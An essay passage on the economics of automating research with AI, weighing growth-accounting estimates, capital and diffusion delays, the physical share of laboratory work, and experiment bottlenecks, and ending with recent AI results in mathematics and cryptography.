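| Account | Growth explained | Part due to research | Share |
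|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | 1.9% a year per hour, 1988–2022 | 0.4 points | A fifth |
| The same, with investment traced to its cause | 1.9% | 0.6 points | A third |
| Jones | 2% a year per person, since the 1950s | 1.0 points | Half |
| Fernald and Jones | 2% a year per hour, 1950–2007 | 1.6 points | Four fifths |

Foreign research probably explains part of the gap. The Bureau's estimate counts only research that private firms in the United States paid for, but American companies also use ideas from laboratories in Germany and Japan.

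The two higher figures shouldn't count as independent evidence that research caused the growth. Fernald and Jones assume that it did. They divide 1.6% annual growth in ideas by 4.2% annual growth in the number of researchers to get 0.38, which they take as the returns to research. In the later paper, Jones attributes to ideas whatever growth remains after the other items. He then sets the returns to research at 1/3 and works out how fast research must have grown to fit, an exercise he calls "back-of-the-envelope". Erdil and Barnett can fairly object that this accounting assumes the point in dispute.

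If Fernald and Jones are right, though, growth is likely to slow without AI, because the rises in schooling and in the share of workers doing research have to end. Only the 0.4 points from population growth could last indefinitely, and falling birth rates could reduce even those. Some of the benefit from AI researchers might then go unnoticed, because they would be keeping growth from falling below about 2%.

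### What a dollar of research is worth

Jones and Summers avoid the problem of tracking individual spillovers by looking at the whole economy. Suppose a country stopped innovating for one year and then carried on with exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, but would reach every later level of income a year late. With growth of 1.8% a year, a discount rate of 5% and R&D spending of 2.7% of GDP, the ratio of benefit to cost is

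(1.8% ÷ 5%) ÷ 2.7% = 13.3

If R&D causes all growth in income per person and the benefits arrive immediately, a dollar of research brings benefits worth $13.30 today. Jones and Summers then relax these assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits take 10 years to arrive | $8.10 |
| Benefits take 20 years to arrive | $4.90 |
| Capital deepening gets separate credit | $8.90 |
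| New ideas need new equipment, so net private investment counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| The same, but all capital deepening counts as a cost | $4.00 |

If research causes only a fifth of growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, the same calculation gives benefits of about $2.70 per dollar, or $1.60 with a ten-year delay. Even on this sceptical view, research would be worth more than it costs. But these are average returns, and extra research could earn less, especially if AI multiplied it quickly and many projects duplicated each other.

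### A small share of growth from a small amount of research

Research may have contributed little because there was so little of it. Erdil and Barnett say that output responds about five times as strongly to labour as to R&D, but that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. These figures imply that adding a given amount of AI labour to research would eventually raise output about four times as much as adding it to ordinary work. The true multiple is lower because part of the response to R&D comes from laboratory equipment.

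The advantage also shrinks as research expands. At a constant elasticity, it disappears once research has about four times its current labour. Erdil and Barnett argue that additional AI workers are more useful elsewhere beyond that point. Companies might not expand research even that far, since other firms would get most of the benefit.

The contribution of research also depends on how fast research effort grows. If effort had grown ten times as fast, and each 1% increase had still brought the same gain, research would have added about four percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.4. AI could make such rapid growth in effort possible by making research much cheaper.

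An input can become extremely cheap without becoming more important. According to Jones and Tonetti, a computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Thinking could also become cheap without becoming more important if experiments limit research.

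Critics of Erdil and Barnett's essay argue that companies may automate AI research early, however much it contributed to past growth. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even while AI workers are expensive to run. Few regulations prevent it, and mistakes matter less than in surgery because a researcher can discard bad ideas and keep the good ones. Erdil and Barnett think that any AI able to do a whole research job, including its practical work and long projects, could already do most other jobs. Even if companies do automate AI research early, doing so could still add less to output than broad automation.

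Critics also object that GDP is the wrong measure for some research, because a cure for cancer, for example, would be worth far more to people than the output it added. Jones and Summers agree that GDP per person largely misses improvements in health, but these improvements would not appear as faster economic growth.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, firms give a task to a machine as soon as it can do the task as cheaply as a worker, so switching saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

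They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks, but machines and people had still improved at their historical rates. TFP growth through 2023 would have been about 1.0 percentage points a year lower than the actual 1.2, a drop of 87%. Machines would have become very good at the tasks they already did, but people's slow progress on the rest would have held output back.

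The result depends on the automation rates that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT, which labelled each task as automated or not in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". If tasks were automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They don't say how much growth would be lost in that case. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution. The lost growth is 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. A February 2026 summary of their talk for Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

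The 87% and the share of growth that came from research overlap, so they can't be treated as separate shares. The gain from the combine harvester, for example, counts as an idea because someone invented it, as capital because farmers bought it, and as automation because it took over work that people used to do. But if Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, ideas that work through machines raise productivity mainly when the machines take on new tasks, so AI researchers who only made machines better at the tasks they already do would soon achieve very little.

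This doesn't mean general-purpose robots are necessary, because American firms automated all those tasks after 1950 with specialised machines and software, such as harvesters, welding arms and spreadsheets. Automated research could lead to many more such inventions, but people would still have to build each machine, install it and reorganise work around it.

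## How long new ideas take to raise output

Some new ideas can raise output quickly because they work with existing equipment and workers. An airline can load a better crew schedule into the computers it already has, and a hospital can start using a safer surgical procedure within weeks. Economists call these ideas "disembodied". An "embodied" idea, such as a more efficient turbine, a longer-lasting battery or a new design of chip factory, raises output only after someone builds equipment or structures that contain it, which takes time.

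Disembodied progress, which requires no new equipment, can raise output substantially by itself. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, describe an American cotton mill, Lawrence No. 2, that installed no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Its output per hour still grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the whole period. If all progress were like this, the need for physical capital would hardly delay the benefits of automated research.

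### How much progress arrives in new equipment

Standard growth accounting can't separate the two kinds of idea, because it treats old and new machines alike. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) separates them using prices. If engineers learn to build a better lathe for the same money, a lathe of any given quality becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. The rate at which this relative price falls shows how fast equipment technology is improving.

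The prices have to allow for quality. A typical new car in 1995 had airbags and antilock brakes, which no new car had in 1965, so if the two cars cost the same after inflation, the 1995 car was cheaper for its quality. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999), a commentary by Gort, Greenwood and Rupert, estimates that quality-adjusted equipment prices had fallen 3.2% a year since the Second World War.

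Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell put this rate into a growth equation:

growth of output per person = (disembodied progress + 0.17 × equipment progress) ÷ 0.70

Equipment earns 17% of income, buildings and other structures earn 13%, and labour earns 70%. Dividing by labour's share, 0.70, adds the investment that better technology makes worthwhile, as dividing by 1 − α did in the growth accounts. *Trend breaks and the long-run implications of investment-specific technological progress* (Moura, 2021) reports that measured output per person grew by 1.34% a year between 1954 and 1990, with 0.77 percentage points of this, or 58%, attributed to progress in equipment.

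Other estimates range widely. The economist Karl Whelan got 25% using official prices, which only partly adjust for quality. Moura, also using official prices, got 32% for 1950 to 2019, but only 4% before 1978 and 76% afterwards. *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (2024) shows a similar rise, from 30–40% before the 1980s to more than 70% since 2000. Moura's share rose partly because the contribution of disembodied progress fell from about 2.3 percentage points a year to 0.25. Moura also warns that computers may account for most of the fall in equipment prices. If so, the method could exaggerate progress in other equipment.

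A large part of recent progress has probably needed new equipment. But growth wouldn't necessarily have been faster if new ideas hadn't needed it, because when ideas arrive at a steady rate, each year's new factories use ideas from some years earlier. The delay matters when research suddenly speeds up, because output doesn't rise until later.

### Doubling technology in a simple economy

A worked example gives a sense of how late. Take an economy in which

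output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Suppose AI researchers find ideas that double A, and nobody needs new equipment to use them. Output doubles at once. The economy can then afford twice as much investment, and capital accumulates until it has risen in proportion to output. By then output is 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as high as it would otherwise have been.

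The second part of the gain arrives slowly. Suppose 7% of capital wears out each year and population and technology together grow 1% a year, for a total of 8%. The standard formula multiplies this total by labour's exponent, 0.6, so 4.8% of the remaining gap closes each year. At that rate, closing half the gap takes about 14 years.

With an embodied idea, even the first doubling takes time, because at 7% annual depreciation half of the old capital is still in use after ten years. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the economy always invests the same share of its output. It also assumes that the embodied idea makes each dollar of new capital about 5.7 times as productive, so that the eventual gains are equal.

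| Years after the discovery | Output relative to its old path, idea usable at once | Output relative to its old path, idea needs new capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Long run | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The embodied idea takes ten years to double output, but over that decade output still grows about seven percentage points a year faster than before. This estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all investment goes into the new design from the first day. In practice, somebody has to build the factories that make the new equipment before anyone can buy it.

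### The record of past inventions

Most past delays were much longer. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Most of these adoption dates were never recorded, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the curve of each technology's use over time. The curve typically rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more gently later, so one that is still steep indicates a late start. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years. A world average therefore overstates the delay in the richest countries, which would probably be the first to use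 inventions from AI.

Lags have also become shorter. In the 2008 draft, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extend the method to 31 technologies, including some recent ones, and find an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
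| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend is probably weaker than it looks, because a technology from 2009 that takes 40 years to spread can't be in the data yet. The fastest technologies also had a head start. 4G, for example, could use many of the masts phone companies had already put up. The 4G figure also counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

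These lags can include time spent improving the technology. The lag for solar power starts with the first silicon cell in 1954, which was far too expensive for ordinary power stations, and engineers spent much of the next half century making cells cheaper. Automated research could shorten that part of the lag.

Even after a technology arrives in a country, it may not be used widely. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have caught up in how soon they adopt technologies but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Within the United States too, the productivity gap between the most productive firms and the rest has been widening, according to research cited by the Economic Innovation Group.

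Old capital can delay the gains from a new technology, as it did when factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, the owner had to give machines their own motors and rearrange the building. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the economic historian Paul David, who attributed the slow change in the early 1900s partly to how long water and steam equipment lasted. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and fabricated metals tended to switch first because they were building new factories anyway.

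Greenwood and Jovanovic list other causes of delay. Workers have to learn the new technology, experienced staff are hard to hire at first, and some firms don't know that a better method exists or that it would suit them. Some firms wait to learn from the mistakes of others. In one study, a new plant became 15% more productive over its first 14 years through learning alone. AI could help with most of these problems by training workers, searching for suitable technologies and passing on other firms' experience. But firms would still have a reason to keep old equipment, such as a steam engine, that still works and is already paid for.

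### When firms replace equipment early

The worked example assumes that firms use old equipment until it wears out, but a large enough improvement would make them scrap it sooner. The owner of an old machine compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one, because the money spent on the old machine is gone either way. Suppose the old machine makes a part for $10 in wages and energy. A new machine that costs $7 per part to run and $4 per part to buy isn't worth buying, because the total is $11. If a better design cuts the running cost to $4, the total falls to $8, and the owner should replace the old machine immediately.

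Firms would also invest more. Suppose investment in the example economy rises from 20% of output to 30% when the discovery is made. With an idea usable at once, output then reaches 3.2 times its old level in 14 years, the time that half of this adjustment takes if investment stays at 20%. The embodied idea doubles output in about six years instead of ten. Consumption needn't fall to fund the extra investment, at least with the idea usable at once. That idea doubles output immediately, so consumption rises by 75% even though it is a smaller share of output.

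However, fast progress can also be a reason to delay buying equipment. If turbines improve by 20% a year, a power company that waits a year gets a better one for the same money, while a company that buys today has to earn its money back before the turbine is obsolete. Equipment factories also have limited capacity, so companies can't all buy at once.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives an idea of how tight those limits are. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses official tables of what each American industry buys from the others to model a rush of investment in an economy that does get general-purpose robots. Even with investors outbidding each other for machinery and construction workers, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay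 the boom. Without robots, though, investors would also have nobody to work in new factories, which is Binder's explanation for why firms don't build many more of them today.

### AI directing human workers

Perhaps AI could make people who do physical work much more productive. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises each of them and coordinates large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold without better robots.

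| Source of the gain | Multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Leading firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People move out of office work that AI now does |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. They call their paper a rough research note and give no timetable, but say AI direction could in principle spread "quite quickly", depending on regulation and people's willingness to adapt. If the tenfold gain took ten years, physical output would grow by about 26% a year over that period. The gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

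Several of the assumptions look generous. The best workers here are three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 700, and some of their advantage must come from strength, dexterity or long practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Leading firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so the first two multiples overlap. These firms also often have better equipment. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using firms two standard deviations above the mean instead of three, but they have no direct measure of how much of the gap better management could close.

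The extra workers also need tools. In the example economy, doubling both the number of workers and what each can do quadruples effective labour. With the same capital, this raises output by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3, and better management brings the total increase to a factor of about seven, rather than 12. Night shifts could get more out of existing machines, but some sites and equipment already run around the clock.

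Doubling the manual workforce would also require AI to take over a large share of all office work, not just research, and the people who had done that work would have to accept manual jobs under constant monitoring. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity might leave people with less freedom.

Still, the proposal matters even if the true gain is far below tenfold. If AI direction only doubled what construction crews and equipment makers produce, firms could install new capital about twice as fast, so embodied ideas would raise output sooner. Construction time limits this, since a factory usually takes one or two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar note that firms have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year, but at a higher cost.

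### Cheaper equipment, dearer buildings

New ideas can also make capital cheaper, so the same spending buys more of it. This has happened for decades with equipment, but not with structures such as buildings. Choi and Lee (2026) estimate in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* that cheaper equipment has added 1.32 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per person since 1970, while the rising relative price of structures has subtracted 0.50 points.

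Most of that loss, 0.38 points, comes from firms having fewer buildings relative to output. The rest comes through research, because more expensive laboratories and offices raise the cost of finding ideas, and slower growth leaves less money for research. About half of the rise in the relative price of construction between 1996 and 2020 came from falling productivity in the industry. Choi and Lee also find this pattern in Japan, Britain, Germany and France. If official statistics understate improvements in building quality by as much as is plausible, the loss shrinks to about 0.25 points.

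AI might reverse the fall in construction productivity by designing buildings that crews can assemble from factory-made parts, or by finding cheaper materials. Past experience gives little reason to assume it would, since measured productivity fell even though researchers had decades to improve construction and building-design software kept getting better. If the causes of the fall are planning rules and the difficulty of organising work on scattered sites, using AI to direct crews might help more than new inventions.

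### A delay or a limit?

In the example economy, the need for capital can't stop growth. Suppose ideas that can be used immediately raise output by 20% a year indefinitely. Capital never fully catches up, so output stays at about 44% of what it would be if capital had kept its old ratio to output. But at 20% growth, that puts output only about four years behind. If all the ideas need new capital, the lag is between six and seven years.

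This result depends on investment growing as fast as output. Without general-purpose robots, people have to construct the buildings, and the supply might not keep up. A harsh test is to assume that the stock of buildings and other structures never grows again, while everything else becomes unlimited. Structures account for 13% of income in the calculation by Greenwood and colleagues. If the elasticity of substitution between structures and everything else is 0.5, output can rise to about 7.7 times its present level. If it is 0.3, output can rise to only 2.4 times its present level. The tenfold rise in research effort considered at the start would eventually raise output in the example economy about 3.4-fold, which is possible with an elasticity of 0.5 but not with 0.3.

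The real limit should be higher, because people add to the stock of buildings every year and could move into construction from other jobs. There may even be no limit, since Choi and Lee estimate that structures and less-skilled labour are good substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.2, and that together they can also replace equipment and skilled labour fairly easily. But these estimates come from the much smaller changes of past decades, so they may not hold if the rest of the economy grows many times larger while construction barely changes.

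The need for physical capital mainly delays a one-time gain from automated research, probably by around a decade for ideas that need new equipment and by much less for those that don't. It is a more serious obstacle to explosive growth because each round of the feedback loop has to wait for people to build more computing capacity.

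## How much of research work is physical

In many fields, finding new ideas takes laboratory work as well as thought. Chemists have to mix compounds, and biologists have to keep cells alive. The more of this work a field needs, the less it gains from automated thinking alone.

### What medical scientists do

O*NET, an American government database, lists the tasks in each occupation and scores their importance. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett judged that six of 14 tasks of medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks.

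Not all of the other eight are manual, because Erdil and Barnett also ruled out tasks that need long projects, teamwork or the interpretation of images. Unlike their essay, the table separates out the tasks whose descriptions clearly involve physical work.

| Type of task | Number | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning is enough (such as writing grant applications) | 6 | 40% |
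| Clearly physical (such as preparing tissue samples) | 3 | 23% |
| Other (such as planning studies of a disease) | 5 | 37% |

AI without robots might therefore do 40% to 77% of this job, with tasks weighted by importance. The upper figure is probably too high, because the last row includes evaluating the effects of drugs and gases, and someone has to run those tests.

Some tasks also combine thinking with manual work. Medical scientists "prepare and analyze" tissue samples, for example, and an AI could do much of the analysis once a person had prepared the sample. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) therefore divides O*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller units, so that diagnosing a faulty heating system counts separately from repairing it.

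### A language model as judge

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer skills but not physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They conclude that much of research involves physical manipulation and the ability to manage complex projects.

They wanted to know whether the reasoning models of early 2025 could soon take over research, so they counted computer skills as an obstacle. That part of their argument has quickly become outdated. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled about every three months since 2024. Only the tasks that need physical presence matter for growth without robots, and better language models don't change which tasks those are.

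A single model's judgement is also unreliable. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three newer models rate the physical difficulty of tasks on a five-point scale. In a trial on 420 tasks, two models gave the same rating about 80% of the time on average, rising to 89% after the models were given each other's reasoning. Language models also tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in prestigious jobs, including their physical difficulty, which could make scientists' work look harder to automate than it is.

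The importance scores don't measure how much time each task takes. The top task for medical scientists, following safety procedures with toxic materials, presumably scores 92 because mistakes are dangerous, not because it takes up most of the day. The scores also don't show which tasks a more intelligent researcher would do much better. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, argues that research rewards high ability far more than most jobs do, so the thinking tasks may matter more than we would expect from their number.

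Using about 19,000 O*NET tasks, Schaal (2025) finds in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that science and management are among the occupations most exposed to automation, while construction, agriculture and maintenance are among the least. This can be consistent with Erdil and Barnett's conclusion, although the two seem opposed, because a biologist does less manual work than a bricklayer but may still do enough of it to delay a project.

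### What research money buys

Spending records come closer to measuring time, because wages depend on hours worked. A third of research spending goes on things other than labour, much of it on buildings, materials and instruments. Benjamin Jones points out that AI has no obvious way to replace many of these.

Labour's share of research spending is not the same as thinking's share, however, because salaries also pay for physical work such as pipetting. If a third of paid research time goes on laboratory work and all non-labour spending counts as physical, thinking accounts for only 44% of the budget. In Jones's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited thinking would then make research at most 3.2 times as productive, compared with 9 times if all labour were thinking. The weight of 0.7 that MacAskill and Moorhouse give to thinking is therefore probably too high for laboratory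 sciences. However, some non-labour spending goes on computers and software, which should be counted as part of thinking.

These shares can also stay high when tools improve. In *Comment on Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Bronwyn Hall examines the spending shares and gives the example of particle physics. According to Jones's account of her comment, computers enormously improved some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people.

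The physical share of research work varies widely between fields, which an average for all research doesn't show. Jones compares an economist who uses government records with a team developing a cancer drug. The economist needs official approval, access to a secure data centre and a lot of code, but no laboratory. The drug team has to find a mutation that drives the cancer and study the protein involved, using equipment such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. Then it has to find a compound that blocks the protein's effect and test it in cells, animals and people.

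Computer and mathematical occupations are at the other extreme. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that AI could handle the thinking in 90% of the tasks in these occupations, and that only 6 of those 90 percentage points are tasks that also need some physical work or presence.

### Where the time goes

Keeping a flask of cells in an incubator costs very little, but the next experiment may have to wait until the cells have grown. Task lists and budgets don't capture this kind of delay. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) that such delays set the pace of biomedical research. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease studies the mice then have to grow old before they give a useful result.

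Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is an assumption, and it leaves out data analysis and writing, which AI can also speed up. If all four steps together took 30% of the time and became 100 times as fast, the project would finish about 1.4 times as fast.

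Many of the delays on Blekhman's list are administrative, not physical. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and ethics approvals, contracts between universities and peer review add more time. Neither better AI nor robots would remove these delays on their own, but funders and universities could shorten them by changing their rules.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed-up came from the laboratory rather than the AI. The example also shows how much time a company can save without general-purpose robots, though getting from one day's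 experimental data to a working drug takes much more work.

### What would limit a very capable AI

Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, accepts that thinking alone isn't enough. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei thinks five things would limit millions of AI systems that were each more capable than a Nobel prize winner:

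- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what anyone may do, particularly to human subjects.
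- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Some of these limits would loosen over time. An AI might develop a test on cells that replaced a test on live animals, or help people build a larger particle accelerator. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that shortages of training data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

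Amodei is much more optimistic about biology than this list might suggest. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many started as small, neglected projects, so money doesn't seem to have been the main limit. Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

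He also argues that biologists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes about 25 years after they first noticed it. But in the 1980s biologists had noticed only a strange pattern of repeated DNA, and experiments did not show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Much of the delay therefore went into finding out what CRISPR does, which would still have required experiments even if cleverer researchers might have run them sooner.

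### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

The fullest argument that AIs could manage with far fewer experiments is in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The page grants that even brilliant thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but says they can also find answers in old data, design faster tests, run many tests at once and build equipment that speeds up the rest.

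One of its examples compares software with space probes. Programmers try things out constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. Engineers can't do that with a probe, so they plan much more carefully and fit as many instruments on board as they can. When experiments are expensive, people already think harder to get more out of each one.

Scientists may choose many experiments badly. In his San Francisco talk, Benjamin Jones described research by Hill and colleagues, who found that papers tend to have less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work. This penalty has grown since the 1970s. Scientists therefore have good reason to stay close to what they know, even when a more promising experiment lies in another field. An AI with broad knowledge could choose more freely. If it raised the share of tested compounds that work from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, a laboratory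 would need a tenth as many tests for each success.

The best experiment may not be practical, though. Robin, an AI system built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a test using material from light-sensing cells and retinal cells taken directly from tissue. A reader points out in a comment on Blekhman's essay that the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line instead, because they were quicker and easier to get.

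Good design can also get more information out of each test. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples contains a virus. Testing them one by one could take 1,023 tests. A technician can instead find it with ten simultaneous tests, each on a mixture of a different half of the samples. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, so no design can always find the right sample with fewer tests. But preparing the mixtures takes 5,120 transfers by hand, about five times as many as testing each sample separately, so this design saves time and tests but not manual work.

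Simulation can replace experiments when scientists already know the rules or have enough data to learn them. For example, AI systems sometimes learn to control robots entirely in simulation. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein because laboratories spent decades measuring the shapes of other proteins. But a drug developer also needs to know what the protein does in a living cell, which can depend on chemical changes that happen after the cell makes it. Simulation helps even less when the underlying rule is unknown. A physicist can calculate what two competing theories predict, but only a measurement can show which is right.

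Sometimes the measurement needed already exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded long before, so careful thinkers had good evidence for the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919. The companion page uses this case to argue that people often demand new experiments they don't need. But the case is a favourable one, because a few equations describe Mercury's orbit very precisely. Biologists rarely have such clean data, and Amodei, who used to work in biology, says the field always lacks clear data that isolate a single effect.

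Experiments that depend on one another are harder to avoid. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, each taking three weeks and followed by a week of thinking. The project takes 80 weeks. Instant thinking cuts this to 60 weeks. If better reasoning also halves the number of experiments, the project takes 30 weeks, about 2.7 times as fast as the original.

A laboratory could save more time by starting the next experiment before the last one finishes. If each experiment has two possible results, the laboratory can run the follow-ups to both at once and ignore the one it doesn't need. Covering five rounds this way takes 31 experiments instead of five. This works only if the missing result is all that delays the next experiment. The laboratory can't start early if it still needs a strain of mice or a purified compound.

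The Human Genome Project shows that better methods can speed up research but can take years to develop. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Automated research could produce such improvements sooner, but people would still have to build the new equipment.

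Better reasoning can replace many experiments, but nobody has measured how many, so it is hard to know whether the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is above or below 1. Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to speed up science enormously, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* that he hasn't thoroughly shown it could do so without hitting bottlenecks that depend on people.

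### Who would do the laboratory work?

Amodei expects AI to act like a senior scientist who tells graduate students which experiments to run. Researchers who now divide their time between desk and laboratory could then spend all of it in the laboratory. Without any hiring, this would double the hours of laboratory work if they spend half their time there today, but raise them by only a quarter if they already spend 80% there. The most physical fields would therefore gain least.

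More experiments also need more materials and equipment. If these make up a third of the budget, doubling them while paying the same wages raises total spending by a third. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* predicts that as hypotheses become easier to produce, the capacity to test them will become the main limit on research. It argues that public money should shift towards instruments and shared facilities.

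Laboratories could also hire more technicians. The United States has roughly 80,000 biological technicians and 60,000 chemical technicians. Several hundred thousand other people do similar work in hospital and diagnostic laboratories, but they are needed there. A tenfold increase in biological and chemical technicians would bring their total to about 1.4 million, less than 1% of the American workforce. A shortage of people therefore needn't prevent a very large expansion.

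Training technicians might take longer than finding them. Blekhman notes that it takes years to train a scientist to work independently. A technician following an AI's instructions would need less independence, but would still need to learn skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling a live mouse or noticing that a culture looks wrong.

Even a large workforce might be slow compared with robots. One comment on Amodei's essay suggests, without giving a calculation, that humanlike robots would speed up physical experiments at least tenfold compared with human workers. That seems high for biology, because cells would grow no faster, although a robot could work through the night and make fewer mistakes.

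## Evidence from research that needs no laboratory

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and cryptographers can test an attack on a computer. If physical experiments are the main constraint on automated research, fields like these should speed up first.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and is about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

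The cost and the human role are clearer for an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher and a model called Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve the effective strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

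We can't infer much about economic growth from either result. Both are successes that companies chose to announce. To estimate the speed-up even within mathematics, we would need to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve, and what people would have achieved in the same time. Knowing that the local smoothing conjecture is true also doesn't directly help businesses produce more. The attack on HAWK may have spared governments and companies the cost of adopting a weak standard, but avoiding that loss doesn't raise measured productivity.

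Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a different complaint on 11 September 2026. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they say that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. This matters for growth because the idea production function assumes that researchers can build on earlier ideas, and a proof that nobody understands may not help them much with later problems. The complaint has less force if the next researcher is also an AI, which might be able to use a computer-checked proof even if no person had understood it.

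### The software feedback loop

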